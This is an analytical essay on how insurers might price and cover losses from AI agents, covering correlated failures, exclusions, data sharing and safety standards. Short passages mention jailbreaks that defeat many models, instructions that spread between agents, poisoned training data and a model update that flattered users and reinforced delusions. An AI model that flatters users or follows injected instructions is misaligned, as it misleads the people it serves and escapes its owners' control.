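If an insurer learns in March that an AI agent has changed, it has to decide how to handle the rest of a policy that runs to December. The contract could let it raise the premium or demand new tests, but businesses buy insurance partly to make their costs predictable, and some may prefer to pay more at the start for a fixed price. The insurer could offer that price for a defined role and an agreed number of payments by the agent, and charge extra if the customer goes beyond either limit.

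### Discounts for safeguards

Other kinds of insurance already offer large discounts for safety. Nuclear insurers' premiums have differed by up to about 40% depending on what engineers found in plant inspections. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for strong security, such as extra login checks and reliable backups. On the $650,000 premium, those discounts would be worth up to about $260,000 and up to $162,500.

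A discount can encourage a customer to buy a safeguard that reduces the insurer's losses. If better monitoring costs $100,000 a year, a 25% discount would more than pay for it. But the insurer should offer that discount only if it expects losses to fall by a similar proportion. In the example, failures would have to fall from ten a year to 7.5. One customer's results couldn't confirm this, because the number could easily change that much by chance. With 100 such customers, failures would fall from about 1,000 to 750, which an insurer could detect within a year if the customers' failures were independent of each other.

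Cyber insurance gives some reason to think careful insurers do better. As ransomware attacks surged, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to better customer selection and stronger security requirements. But the groups are sorted by their results, so luck alone would produce some gap, and an insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security.

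A safeguard that limits the size of a loss is much easier to price without a claims history than one that makes losses less frequent. Suppose each costly failure in the example is a single wrong payment, and the company stops its agent from paying more than $10,000 unless someone properly checks and approves the payment. The expected loss falls from $400,000 to at most $100,000. The reduction is at least 75% whether the agent fails ten times a year or 50. The company would also need a daily limit, or the agent might split one $40,000 payment into four.

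An insurer can also use the contract to limit its losses. If it limits payouts on this policy to $1 million a year and charges $650,000, claims can't exceed the premium by more than $350,000, however bad its estimate of the failure rate. With a $50 million limit and the same premium, they could exceed it by $49.35 million. Insurers that are unsure of the failure rate therefore have good reason to keep limits low, even though the largest users of agents need much more cover.

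## Whether one failure could hit thousands of policyholders at once

A low policy limit caps what an insurer can lose on one customer, but it protects the insurer much less if a fault in a widely used AI model causes losses for thousands of customers in the same week. Trout and colleagues consider this accumulation risk the most uncertain part of the price of an AI policy.

### Why insurance needs losses to be independent

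Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The average cost is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is:

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $10 million

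Minimum capital is usually based on a year so bad that it comes only once in 200 years. Such a year would cost about $126 million, so the insurer needs about $26 million beyond its average claims.

Now suppose that only half of the average cost comes from independent losses, and the other half comes from the failure of an AI model that many customers share. The failure happens once in 100 years on average and costs 5,000 customers $1 million each, which adds $50 million a year to the average (1% × $5 billion). The total average is still $100 million a year. But the 1-in-200-year loss rises to about $5 billion, because the failure is more likely than a 1-in-200-year event and any year that includes it costs at least that much.

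The extra capital makes the cover far more expensive. If investors want a 10% annual return on their capital, the first insurer has to earn them $2.6 million a year, or $260 per policy. The second has to earn them about $495 million, or $49,500 per policy. Both also have to charge enough to cover average claims of $10,000 per policy. Few businesses would pay nearly $60,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. A large insurer could hold somewhat less capital, because its home and motor policies are unlikely to produce very large losses in the same year as its AI policies.

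Selling more policies makes an insurer's total claims more predictable only when losses are independent. In that case, growing from 10,000 policies to 40,000 cuts the standard deviation of total claims from 10% of their average to 5%. But if half of the customers use the same AI model, the same growth raises the loss from a failure of that model from $5 billion to $20 billion.

The insurer could also meet the capital standard and still be in danger. If the model failed once in 500 years instead of once in 100, and independent losses kept the average at $100 million, the 1-in-200-year loss would be about $117 million. That is less than in the first case, though a single failure could still cost $5 billion.

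### How concentrated the suppliers are

Trout and colleagues write that three foundation model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have over 80% of the business market. The market has since become more concentrated. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending, Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses pay to connect their own software to AI models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Their combined share is 95%, up from 88% a year earlier.

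Menlo invests in Anthropic, and another survey put OpenAI first. In a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, OpenAI has about 56% of business spending on models. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that the survey covered 100 chief information officers at very large companies, who expected the same three providers to have 89% of the market in 2026. Menlo and a16z disagree about which provider leads, but both describe three companies receiving about nine-tenths of the spending.

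The largest provider's share matters more to an insurer than the combined share, because a fault at one provider doesn't usually affect the others. On Menlo's figures, the largest share rose from 40% to 55% in a year. If an insurer had 10,000 customers who each used one provider, split in the same proportions, the worst failure at a single provider would affect 5,500 of them, up from 4,000 a year earlier.

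However, spending is an imperfect guide to how many customers a failure would harm, because one bank can spend as much on AI as a thousand small firms. Menlo also finds that open-source models, which a company can download and run itself, account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage. The three large providers therefore have at most about 81% of usage.

Cloud companies rent out the computers that most agents run on, and their market is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26% of the world market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined 61% is close to the 60% in the July report and has barely changed in a year. These shares cover all cloud services, so the shares for AI agents could differ. Google also provides models, so a serious failure there could affect its models and its cloud customers together. Trout and colleagues think the large cloud companies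 have proved they can recover quickly from faults, but the model providers haven't yet.

### Faults that spread without an outage

A provider can cause trouble for many businesses while its service is running normally. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, but withdrew the update a week later after users complained that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. If financial advice agents at 500 firms ran on a model that received such an update, they might all start approving of clients' bad ideas in the same week.

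Businesses that use different models can still share a tool. Researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building agents, that affected every agent built with it and could have let attackers extract confidential customer data. Researchers have also reported a serious weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to other software. Trout and colleagues note that security researchers found most of the known flaws of this kind before criminals exploited them at scale.

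Nearly all current models may share some weaknesses. Researchers have shown that one technique can defeat the safeguards of many models, and that a malicious instruction can copy itself from one agent to the next like a computer worm. An attacker could also corrupt training data that several providers use. As of July 2026, these attacks existed only as demonstrations, and none had caused a major loss.

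A new model can also raise losses across an insurer's whole business even if its customers' agents work properly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If criminals gained access to such a model, every business that used the affected software would become easier to attack, including those that don't use agents.

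A court ruling can also affect many policyholders at once. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Suppose an insurer covers 4,000 companies whose agents talk to customers, and each company has five disputes a year over a $2,000 discount that an agent offered by mistake. If a high court ruled that companies must honour all such offers, the insurer could owe $40 million a year that it hadn't expected. The ruling might also apply to disputes from earlier years, for which the insurer can no longer raise premiums.

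Agents could also cause widespread losses by reacting to one another. Suppose 200 retailers use agents to match competitors' prices. One agent misreads a price and cuts its own to $4, the others follow, and each retailer loses $150,000 before anyone notices. Together they lose $30 million, even though 199 of the agents did what their owners had asked. Something similar happened on a small scale in early 2023, when users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing then found those posts in its searches, which made the persona easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

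### How much backups and fast repairs help

Three things make a simultaneous failure less likely or less costly. Most developers of AI applications have a backup model provider, according to Trout and colleagues. Each provider also runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. And developers repair and replace AI software so often that a hidden flaw has less time to cause damage than asbestos did.

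These protections work against some failures much better than others:

| Failure | Second provider | Several model families | Fast repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's service goes down | Helps a lot | Helps if only one family is down | Shorten the interruption |
| An update makes a model give bad answers | Helps once someone notices | Helps once someone notices | Limit the damage, but can't undo payments |
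| An attack works on nearly all models | Helps little | Helps little | Help a lot if customers install them |
| A court widens liability | No help | No help | No help with past losses |
| Agents react badly to one another | Helps little | Might help if the agents behave differently | Help once someone finds the cause |

A second provider helps most in an outage, because the software can detect that the first has stopped responding and switch automatically. If the first provider's model still answers but gets bank details wrong, nothing triggers the switch.

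Some evidence suggests that businesses could switch AI providers. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both. But a company might use one for writing emails and the other for programming, without having tested either as a replacement for the other.

A backup can also fail at the same time as the main provider. Suppose two providers are each down for 88 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down together for less than an hour. But if both rent computers from the same cloud company, and that company's outages cause nine of each provider's 88 hours, they will be down together for nearly ten hours. The backup may also struggle with the extra demand. Based on Menlo's spending figures, OpenAI would have to handle about 2.8 times its normal business if all of Anthropic's customers switched to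 it.

Software repairs have become faster. With help from Mythos, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. But frequent updates can also spread a new fault to every customer at once, as happened with an ordinary security product in 2024.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but many customers had to repair their machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Delta alone put its losses at about $500 million. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected less than 1% of Windows computers, so a supplier with a far smaller market share than Anthropic's can still cause major disruption.

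Insured losses from the outage were small compared with the total damage. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. CyberCube estimated that cyber insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Even the higher figure was about a tenth of the premiums cyber insurers collected worldwide in a year.

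Cyber policies often have a waiting period, such as ten hours, before they pay for lost business. A company that recovers in nine hours can claim nothing. If a company loses $50,000 an hour and its systems are down for 14 hours, it loses $700,000 but can claim only $200,000, for the last four hours.

Waiting periods would protect insurers if a model provider went down for an afternoon, as they did in the CrowdStrike outage. They wouldn't help if a faulty update made thousands of agents pay the wrong suppliers, because liability and crime policies don't usually have waiting periods. The CrowdStrike outage is reassuring about short interruptions, but it provides little evidence about agents that keep working and do the wrong thing.

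### The order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, including Mythos and Fable 5, according to the *New York Times*. Trout and colleagues link such restrictions to officials' doubts that the safeguards were strong enough for such powerful systems. A business outside the US could have lost the model its agents relied on without any fault at Anthropic.

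Trout and colleagues, whose report came out a month later, don't mention any insurance claim over the order. A business might have struggled to make one. The most relevant cover is contingent business interruption insurance, which pays when a supplier's failure disrupts the policyholder's business. Suppose a Dutch travel company lost $30,000 a day for six days while it moved its booking agent to another model. It could claim the $180,000 only if its policy treated a government order as a supplier's failure. The insurer could argue that Anthropic's systems were working and the company had lost permission to use them.

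The order still shows that one decision can cut off customers in many countries from a model at once. If 2,000 insured companies had the same loss as the Dutch company, and their policies did cover government orders, insurers would owe $360 million. The order applied only to the most advanced models, so many businesses could presumably have switched to an older model or another provider's. An order covering all of a provider's models would test insurers much more severely.

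### Why insurers exclude failures of model providers

Insurers that sell AI policies currently limit their losses from a single widespread failure in two ways, according to Trout and colleagues. They keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars, and they exclude some losses that begin with a model provider, such as large outages. Unlike a general AI exclusion, this still leaves the customer covered for mistakes that come from its own software or set-up.

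The earlier insurer with 10,000 policies shows why a provider exclusion is attractive. It could also use a sub-limit, paying each customer no more than $50,000 for losses from a failure of the shared model:

| Cover for the shared model's failure | Average claims a year | 1-in-200-year claims | Loss left with customers if the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $100 million | $5.05 billion | None |
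| $50,000 sub-limit | $52.5 million | $300 million | $4.75 billion |
| Exclusion | $50 million | $69 million | $5 billion |

The exclusion makes the insurer much safer and cuts its average claims in half, so it could charge far less. But its customers would bear the whole $5 billion loss. The sub-limit would leave them with nearly as large a loss, though $50,000 might be enough to keep a small firm open while it moved to another model.

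Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk is currently low, or manageable with exclusions, because most businesses still use agents for narrow tasks, though they expect this to change quickly. Their judgement is more convincing for new AI policies than for the rest of the market, because a policy that doesn't mention AI is unlikely to exclude a model provider's mistakes. Most of insurers' exposure to agents is in such policies.

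### Proving that the model was at fault

An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. This should be fairly easy for an outage, because the provider will have records of when its service was down. It is much harder for a wrong answer, which could come from the model, the customer's instructions, the documents the agent looked up or the software that connects them.

An investigator could test how much the model contributed to the errors by sending it the same requests without the customer's software. Suppose that, out of 1,000 refund requests, the model alone gets 30 wrong and the complete system gets 300 wrong. The customer's software has made errors ten times as common, but the model would have made some of them anyway. An exclusion for losses "arising from" the model's errors might remove all of the cover, a tenth of it or none, depending on how a court read those words.

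The test also requires records of the exact requests, the instructions the company gave the agent, the documents it retrieved and the version of the model it used. If the provider has retired that version, nobody outside the provider may be able to repeat the test. Sometimes the customer never had part of the evidence. For example, if an agent followed a malicious instruction on a web page, the page's owner may have since changed or deleted the page.

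Missing records would often help the customer, because the insurer could not prove its case. A customer whose policy has a provider exclusion therefore has a reason to keep poor logs, unless the policy requires good ones.

Even with good logs, a full investigation would be too expensive for most claims. If it cost $150,000, an insurer wouldn't order one to avoid paying $90,000. An investigation could be worth the money when one fault causes thousands of claims, because the insurer needs to establish only once that an update damaged the model. The insurer would still have to check whether each customer's software had made the problem worse.

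The policy wording could avoid some of these arguments. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding hallucinations (facts that a model invents), outages and defects in the model. But a hallucination may harm only one customer, and excluding all hallucinations would remove much of what businesses want to insure. An insurer could instead exclude a provider's fault only if it harmed, say, more than 100 of the insurer's customers within a week. This would limit the exclusion to accumulated losses, but a customer wouldn't know whether it was covered until the insurer had counted how many others were harmed.

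### Whether many losses count as one event

Insurers and reinsurers also need to agree on when separate losses count as one event. Suppose a faulty model update costs 300 customers $500,000 each, or $150 million in total. The insurer has reinsurance that pays for losses above $50 million from any one event. If the update is one event, the reinsurer owes $100 million. If each customer's loss is a separate event, none exceeds $50 million and the reinsurer owes nothing.

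Aggregation clauses in insurance policies are meant to determine when losses that share a cause or are otherwise related count as one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened at the same time and place, which is little help when the same model makes similar mistakes for customers on four continents over three weeks. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies name the connecting factor, for example by specifying whether similar errors from one bad set of training data count as a single loss.

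### Modelling an AI catastrophe

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate how much a hurricane or earthquake would cost them. They also model some cyber disasters. Lloyd's of London already has a scenario in which a large cloud company fails, which would also stop many AI agents from working.

A model of an AI catastrophe would start with a specific failure and estimate how many customers it would affect and how much each would lose. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, 6,000 of them use agents, and 55% of those 6,000 rely mainly on one provider. A three-day outage at that provider would affect 3,300 customers. If 40% of them had a working backup, the other 1,980 would lose business. At $20,000 a day each, their losses over the three days would total about $119 million.

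A faulty update needs a separate estimate because a backup might not help. If the same 3,300 customers kept using the model, a tenth of them let their agents make payments, and each of those 330 lost $500,000, the total would be $165 million. The insurer could produce either estimate fairly easily if it knew which provider each customer used, whether the customer had tested a backup, and what its agents could do, but most insurers haven't asked for this information.

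The probability of each failure is harder to estimate. An insurer can study more than a century of hurricanes, but businesses have relied on AI agents for only a few years, so the insurer would have to use expert judgement and test a range of probabilities. The $165 million failure would add $8.25 million a year to average claims if it happened once in 20 years, or $825,000 if it happened once in 200 years.

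In July 2026, Trout and colleagues wrote that much of this work had yet to be done, and that nobody was systematically tracking what share of agents depended on the same providers, cloud companies or data sources. They called on risk modellers such as Moody's and Verisk, academic groups such as the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, and the Bank of England and its insurance regulator to develop formal scenarios with estimated losses. A British House of Commons committee had made a similar call in January.

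Trout and colleagues also suggest using an existing US government programme. Each year the Federal Insurance Office asks insurers that cover terrorism to model a particular attack, and it could choose one in which the attackers use AI. Insurers would then examine one kind of AI catastrophe, but not what happens when a provider accidentally releases a faulty update. To test that, regulators or Lloyd's would have to ask every insurer to model the same faulty update.

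## Whether insurers will share data and agree on standards

To estimate what a faulty AI update would cost, an insurer needs to know how past ones have affected other insurers' customers as well as its own. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool this data and agree on common standards for AI agents. They argue that insurers would then set better prices and prevent more losses, so the market would grow for all of them. But they expect ordinary competition to keep most claims data private, because an insurer that understands a new risk better than its rivals can attract the safest customers.

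### Why an insurer might keep its data to itself

Pooling data helps insurers most while claims are rare. Suppose ten insurers each receive 25 claims a year over AI agents. Chance typically moves each insurer's count by about 20% (√25 / 25), but moves their combined total of 250 claims by about 6% (√250 / 250).

Competition can stop insurers from pooling data even when they would all gain from it. For example, two insurers might each earn $10 million a year if neither shares its data and $14 million if both do. If only one shares, it would earn $7 million and its rival, which now has both sets of data, would earn $16 million. Each insurer earns more by withholding its data, whatever the other does, so both withhold and each earns $10 million instead of $14 million.

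A pool can remove much of this temptation by giving data only to insurers that contribute. The largest insurers may still hesitate. If an insurer with data on 200 claims joins ten small rivals with five claims each, it gains data on 50 claims, while each small rival gains data on 245.

Trout and colleagues think private data will be less valuable for AI than for cyber insurance, because agents change so fast that the data go stale within months. But pooled data go stale just as quickly. Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that claims can take a year or more to affect an insurer's prices and requirements. A useful pool would need prompt reports of incidents and near misses, which companies are especially reluctant to disclose.

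They also argue that data on AI failures are less sensitive than data on cyber attacks. How often an agent invents facts, for example, identifies nobody and is of little use to attackers. This argument is convincing for averages, but less so for the detailed records needed to explain a failure. The log of a mistaken refund may contain a customer's name and account number, and a list of the safeguards that fail most often could be useful to an attacker. Trout and colleagues consider anonymising such records a solvable engineering problem, and point out that airlines already share safety reports through confidential systems, including one run by NASA.

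### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest recent example of insurers entering a fast-changing technical market. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides its history into three phases centred on experimentation, then data breaches, then ransomware. Insurers kept most of their incident data private for much of that history.

Seven insurers, including AIG, Beazley and Chubb, founded CyberAcuView in June 2021 to pool their cyber data (Carrier Management, 2021). That was more than two decades after the first cyber policies. In September 2023 CyberAcuView helped launch an index of US cyber events that cost insurers more than $500 million (Insurance Journal, 2023). Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index* reports that CyberAcuView collected data from only about 40% to 50% of the US market, and that insurers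 had to contribute data to receive any. The analytics company Verisk runs a separate exchange, and its *Strength in numbers* describes the industry's data as still scattered among individual companies.

Trout and colleagues blame this slow coordination for many of the market's problems, including narrow policies, low limits, disputed claims and volatile prices. Prices rose sharply as ransomware claims surged during the pandemic. They eased after more insurers entered the market, and US premiums fell for the first time in 2024, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026).

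Insurers find it hard to demand better security when prices are low and competition is strong. If one insurer requires multi-factor authentication, an extra login check, and its rivals don't, customers who don't want the trouble can go elsewhere. Trout and colleagues think the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021 might have been smaller if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed all insurers to require multi-factor authentication earlier. They want the same approach for AI agents, starting with limits on the tools and data an agent can reach.

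Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that the cyber insurance market grew by 31% a year between 2017 and 2022 but only 5% a year from 2022 to 2026. They put worldwide premiums at $15.3 billion in 2024, and Munich Re's *Global cyber risk and insurance survey 2026* puts them at nearly $15 billion in 2025. Trout and colleagues use $16 billion, citing Munich Re's *From gap to gains*.

Private data may not be the main reason growth in cyber insurance slowed. Currat and colleagues find that growth stalled while cover was becoming cheaper and easier to buy, and that a lack of demand explains more of the gap in cover than a lack of supply. If insurers' poor data were the main obstacle, falling prices should have attracted more buyers. Munich Re thinks simpler policies and clearer wording would help sell more cover. The cyber market's record therefore gives more support to common wording than to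 pooled data as a way to attract customers, although pooled data could still make prices more accurate.

### How much of the world's cyber losses insurers pay for

Trout and colleagues compare the $16 billion in premiums with total cyber losses "in the tens of trillions", then say that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. These figures are incompatible. The table shows what insurers would have to pay each year to cover those shares, and the most they could cover if they spent all their premiums on claims.

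| Total cyber losses a year | Cost of covering 1% | Cost of covering 10% | Share that $16 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 billion | 1.6% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.16% |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $2 trillion | 0.08% |

If total losses were $20 trillion, covering 1% of them would cost more than 12 times the $16 billion that insurers collect. That $16 billion could cover 10% of losses only if they totaled $160 billion or less.

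"Tens of trillions" is also well above other annual estimates. The Geneva Association (2023) gives a range of $1 trillion to $8 trillion for cybercrime, and Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Munich Re's range of $1 trillion to $9.5 trillion. Both call their figures "guesstimates". Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* projects $14 trillion for 2028. Trout and colleagues may have used a total for several years, but they don't say so.

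Insurers clearly pay for a very small share of cyber losses, but nobody knows total losses well enough to calculate that share precisely. Currat and colleagues put it at about 1%, while a Munich Re executive quoted in Reinsurance News puts it below 5% and possibly as low as 1%. The share is plausibly as high as 1% only if total losses are near the bottom of the estimated range.

In an average breach at an insured company, insurance pays for only 28% of the losses, according to a trade publication cited by Trout and colleagues. At that rate, the company would pay $720,000 of a $1 million loss itself. Selling more policies wouldn't by itself close this gap, because these companies are already insured.

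### Underwriters Laboratories

Trout and colleagues use the history of electrical safety to show that insurers can cooperate. In 1894, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because they were worried about fires from electrical equipment. UL wrote safety standards and tested products against them. The UL mark became an informal requirement for insurance, and many retailers wouldn't stock electrical goods without it.

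Insurers helped to create this system, but much of its force came from public authorities. UL's standards were voluntary. Over time, building codes began to require that products such as fire sprinklers pass tests by an approved body, and courts and regulators referred to the standards too. Insurers also helped to form the National Fire Protection Association, which drafted the electrical codes, but public authorities had to adopt and enforce them.

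The main example of lives saved dates from long after 1894. In 1996 UL published a standard for arc-fault circuit interrupters, devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking in a home's wiring. The US electrical code required them from 1999. Engineers at the US consumer safety agency estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

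That is a fall of 27%, or about 40% per person. The decline doesn't establish how many fires the devices prevented, because homes also gained newer wiring and appliances over those 23 years. A better test would compare similar homes with and without the devices. Insurers no longer fund UL, so this case is stronger evidence that an institution they founded can remain useful than of what insurers themselves achieve.

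The timetable would also be far too slow for AI agents. UL investigated the technology in 1995, and the code required it four years later. If the length of task an agent can finish doubles every four months, it would double 12 times in those four years.

Property insurers also share a way of scoring fire risk. The Insurance Services Office rates communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire services, water supply and emergency communications, and a better rating leads to lower premiums. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar score for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring and test results. A company could then see which improvement would save it the most money, and wouldn't have to answer different questions from every insurer.

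### The Closed Claims Project

The other main precedent concerns deaths under anaesthetic. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project. Insurers gave researchers confidential files on claims that had already ended, and the researchers looked for patterns in what had gone wrong. The results informed new safety practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them received premium discounts of 15% to 25%.

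Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues write that many consider the project and other insurers' efforts a major cause. Insurers contributed their claims files and the ability to reward safer practice with money, neither of which doctors could easily have supplied alone.

However, the project can't account for the whole fall in deaths. It began in the mid-1980s, so any improvement before then had other causes. Hospitals were also adopting better monitoring equipment, including devices that measure blood oxygen and warn staff before brain damage occurs. The claims files may have led some hospitals to buy this equipment sooner, but it would probably have reduced deaths anyway. Estimates of the death rate also depend on how researchers separate deaths caused by the anaesthetic from those caused by the illness or the operation.

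Death and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s, either because there were fewer of these severe claims or because there were more claims of other kinds. Starting from 100 claims, 56 of them severe, the share would fall to 32% if severe claims dropped to 21 and the other 44 stayed the same. It would also fall to 32% if the other claims rose to 119 and severe claims stayed the same. Anaesthetists' premiums fell substantially even though the average payment per paid claim rose, which makes the second explanation less likely.

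An AI version of the project would need to work much faster. An anaesthetist in 1990 could still learn from an operation in 1980, because patients' bodies hadn't changed. An insurer studying an agent's mistake from two years ago might find that its developer had since replaced both the model and the software around it. Some lessons would last longer, such as the need for a person to approve large payments.

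### Whether insurance makes customers safer

Insurance can also make customers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company has a 10% chance a year of a $1 million cyber loss, and a $30,000 safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the company $50,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. If a policy pays 80% of any loss, the safeguard saves the company only $10,000, so the company has little reason to buy it.

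The insurer saves the other $40,000, so it could offer a $25,000 discount to customers with the safeguard. The company would then gain $35,000 from a safeguard that costs $30,000, and the insurer would still save $15,000. But this works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. Common standards could make such checks cheaper.

*Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) reviews theoretical studies with similarly mixed conclusions. Several found that a market for cyber insurance lowers the security of connected computer systems, even though it reduces costs for individual users. Another found that insurance can lead users to invest more in security if they perceive risks in certain ways. Cyber insurance may also encourage criminals, because insured victims have more money for a ransom.

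Trout and colleagues use data on loss ratios to answer scholars who doubt that cyber insurers improve security. They write that the top quartile of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups had loss ratios on average 29% lower than the market's over eight years, though their chart covers only seven, from 2018 to 2024. They argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain the wide gap between the best and worst insurers, and also credit careful customer selection, required safeguards and advice to customers.

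An insurer can improve its results by choosing customers with lower expected losses, without making anyone safer. Suppose two insurers each have 1,000 customers, and every customer pays $10,000. One insurer accepts only companies with expected losses of $3,000, and the other accepts companies with expected losses of $9,000. Their loss ratios would be 30% and 90%, even though neither had prevented any attacks.

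Selection can still reduce harm indirectly if a company that an insurer turns away improves its security to get cover. Researchers would need to follow both rejected and accepted companies to find out whether this happens.

The chart also doesn't establish that the same insurers do well each year. If luck alone decided the ranking, an insurer would have a one in four chance of finishing in the best quarter in any year, and about a one in 16,000 chance of doing so seven years in a row. An insurer that did would almost certainly be doing something better than its rivals. Trout and colleagues do, however, point to Beazley and Corvus, which combine insurance with security services and report similarly low loss ratios.

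They also cite a survey of German businesses, published by the insurer Allianz Commercial, in which losses to insured companies rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Companies that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously than those that don't, which could explain some of the difference.

Currat and colleagues report that the number of cyber claims is stabilising or falling in some parts of the market, mainly because insured companies have become more resilient. This is more direct evidence of better security. But those companies might have improved their security because they feared ransomware, regardless of what their insurers required.

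To test whether its requirements reduce successful attacks, an insurer could require a new safeguard from each customer at renewal. Customers who renewed in January would need the safeguard six months before those who renewed in July. If the two groups were otherwise similar and the January group had fewer successful attacks between January and June, the requirement would be a likely cause. Insurers could test safeguards for AI agents in the same way.

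Car safety is a more encouraging precedent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, publishes crash ratings, and manufacturers redesign their cars to score better. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted. A redesign also protects drivers with any insurer, or none, whereas an insurer's discount affects only its own customers.

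### Four standards and an agent that invents an answer

Trout and colleagues compare four standards that an insurer might use for AI agents:

- ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, which has no connection to the Insurance Services Office;
- the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance;
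- AIUC-1, from AIUC.

Their main example is an agent that invents facts. The four standards treat this problem very differently.

| Standard | What it requires or recommends for invented answers | Certificate | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Companies must define and document how they check a system, but it doesn't mention invented answers | Yes | Every few years, probably five |
| NIST's framework | Names the problem and recommends ways to measure and reduce it, but requires nothing | No | Every few years |
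| STAR for AI | Has a general control for invalid outputs, with no specific safeguards against invented answers | Yes | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Prescribes specific safeguards, and the agent must pass tests by an outside evaluator | Yes | Quarterly |

A phone company's AI customer service agent might wrongly promise customers that they can cancel without a fee. The company could meet the relevant ISO 42001 requirement with a documented plan for checking the agent, even if the plan included no checks for invented promises. The company would find the problem and suggested safeguards described in NIST's framework, but it could ignore them.

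An auditor using STAR for AI would ask how the company catches invalid outputs in general. An AIUC-1 auditor would look for particular safeguards, such as a filter that checks whether the company's own documents support each answer, and citations that let customers check it themselves. Under AIUC-1, the agent would also have to reach a set score in standardised tests, which an evaluator would repeat every quarter.

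In this comparison, AIUC-1 gives an insurer the most specific evidence about invented answers, but AIUC employees helped write the comparison. According to a note in the report, three of its authors work for AIUC, although the title page lists four. According to the note, these employees judged every standard on the same points and described AIUC-1's disadvantages, and other co-authors checked the section for fairness but took no position on which standard is better.

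AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the other standards, and companies must keep up with its frequent revisions. It also has no controls for cloud companies or foundation model providers, so it does little about the faults that could affect thousands of customers at once. ISO 42001 applies to many more kinds of AI and needs revising less often.

Trout and colleagues compare what the standards require, not how many losses companies have after certification. An agent could pass every AIUC-1 test and still make the rare, expensive mistake that insurers fear most, because finding such mistakes can take hundreds of thousands of tests. AIUC released the standard only in 2025, so insurers have had little time to collect data on claims involving certified agents.

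Currat and colleagues warn that if many cyber insurers rely on the same security frameworks, risk may become more concentrated across the market. For AI agents, a standard that overlooked one kind of attack could lead every insurer to accept agents with the same weakness. Currat and colleagues also find that meeting a standard isn't enough by itself, and that an insurer learns more by also assessing a company's wider attitude to risk.

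Competing insurers may be reluctant to adopt AIUC-1 because AIUC sells insurance, so requiring the standard would mean sending their customers to a competitor for certification. UL, by contrast, was a non-profit that several insurers had founded together. An independent body with control over AIUC-1 might find it easier to win insurers' support.

### What a certificate is worth in court

A common standard could also reduce legal uncertainty by helping courts decide what a careful company should do. However, Trout and colleagues expect US courts to rely mainly on NIST's framework, because the courts already prefer NIST's free public guidance in cybersecurity cases. A company with an AIUC-1 or ISO 42001 certificate could still lose a negligence case.

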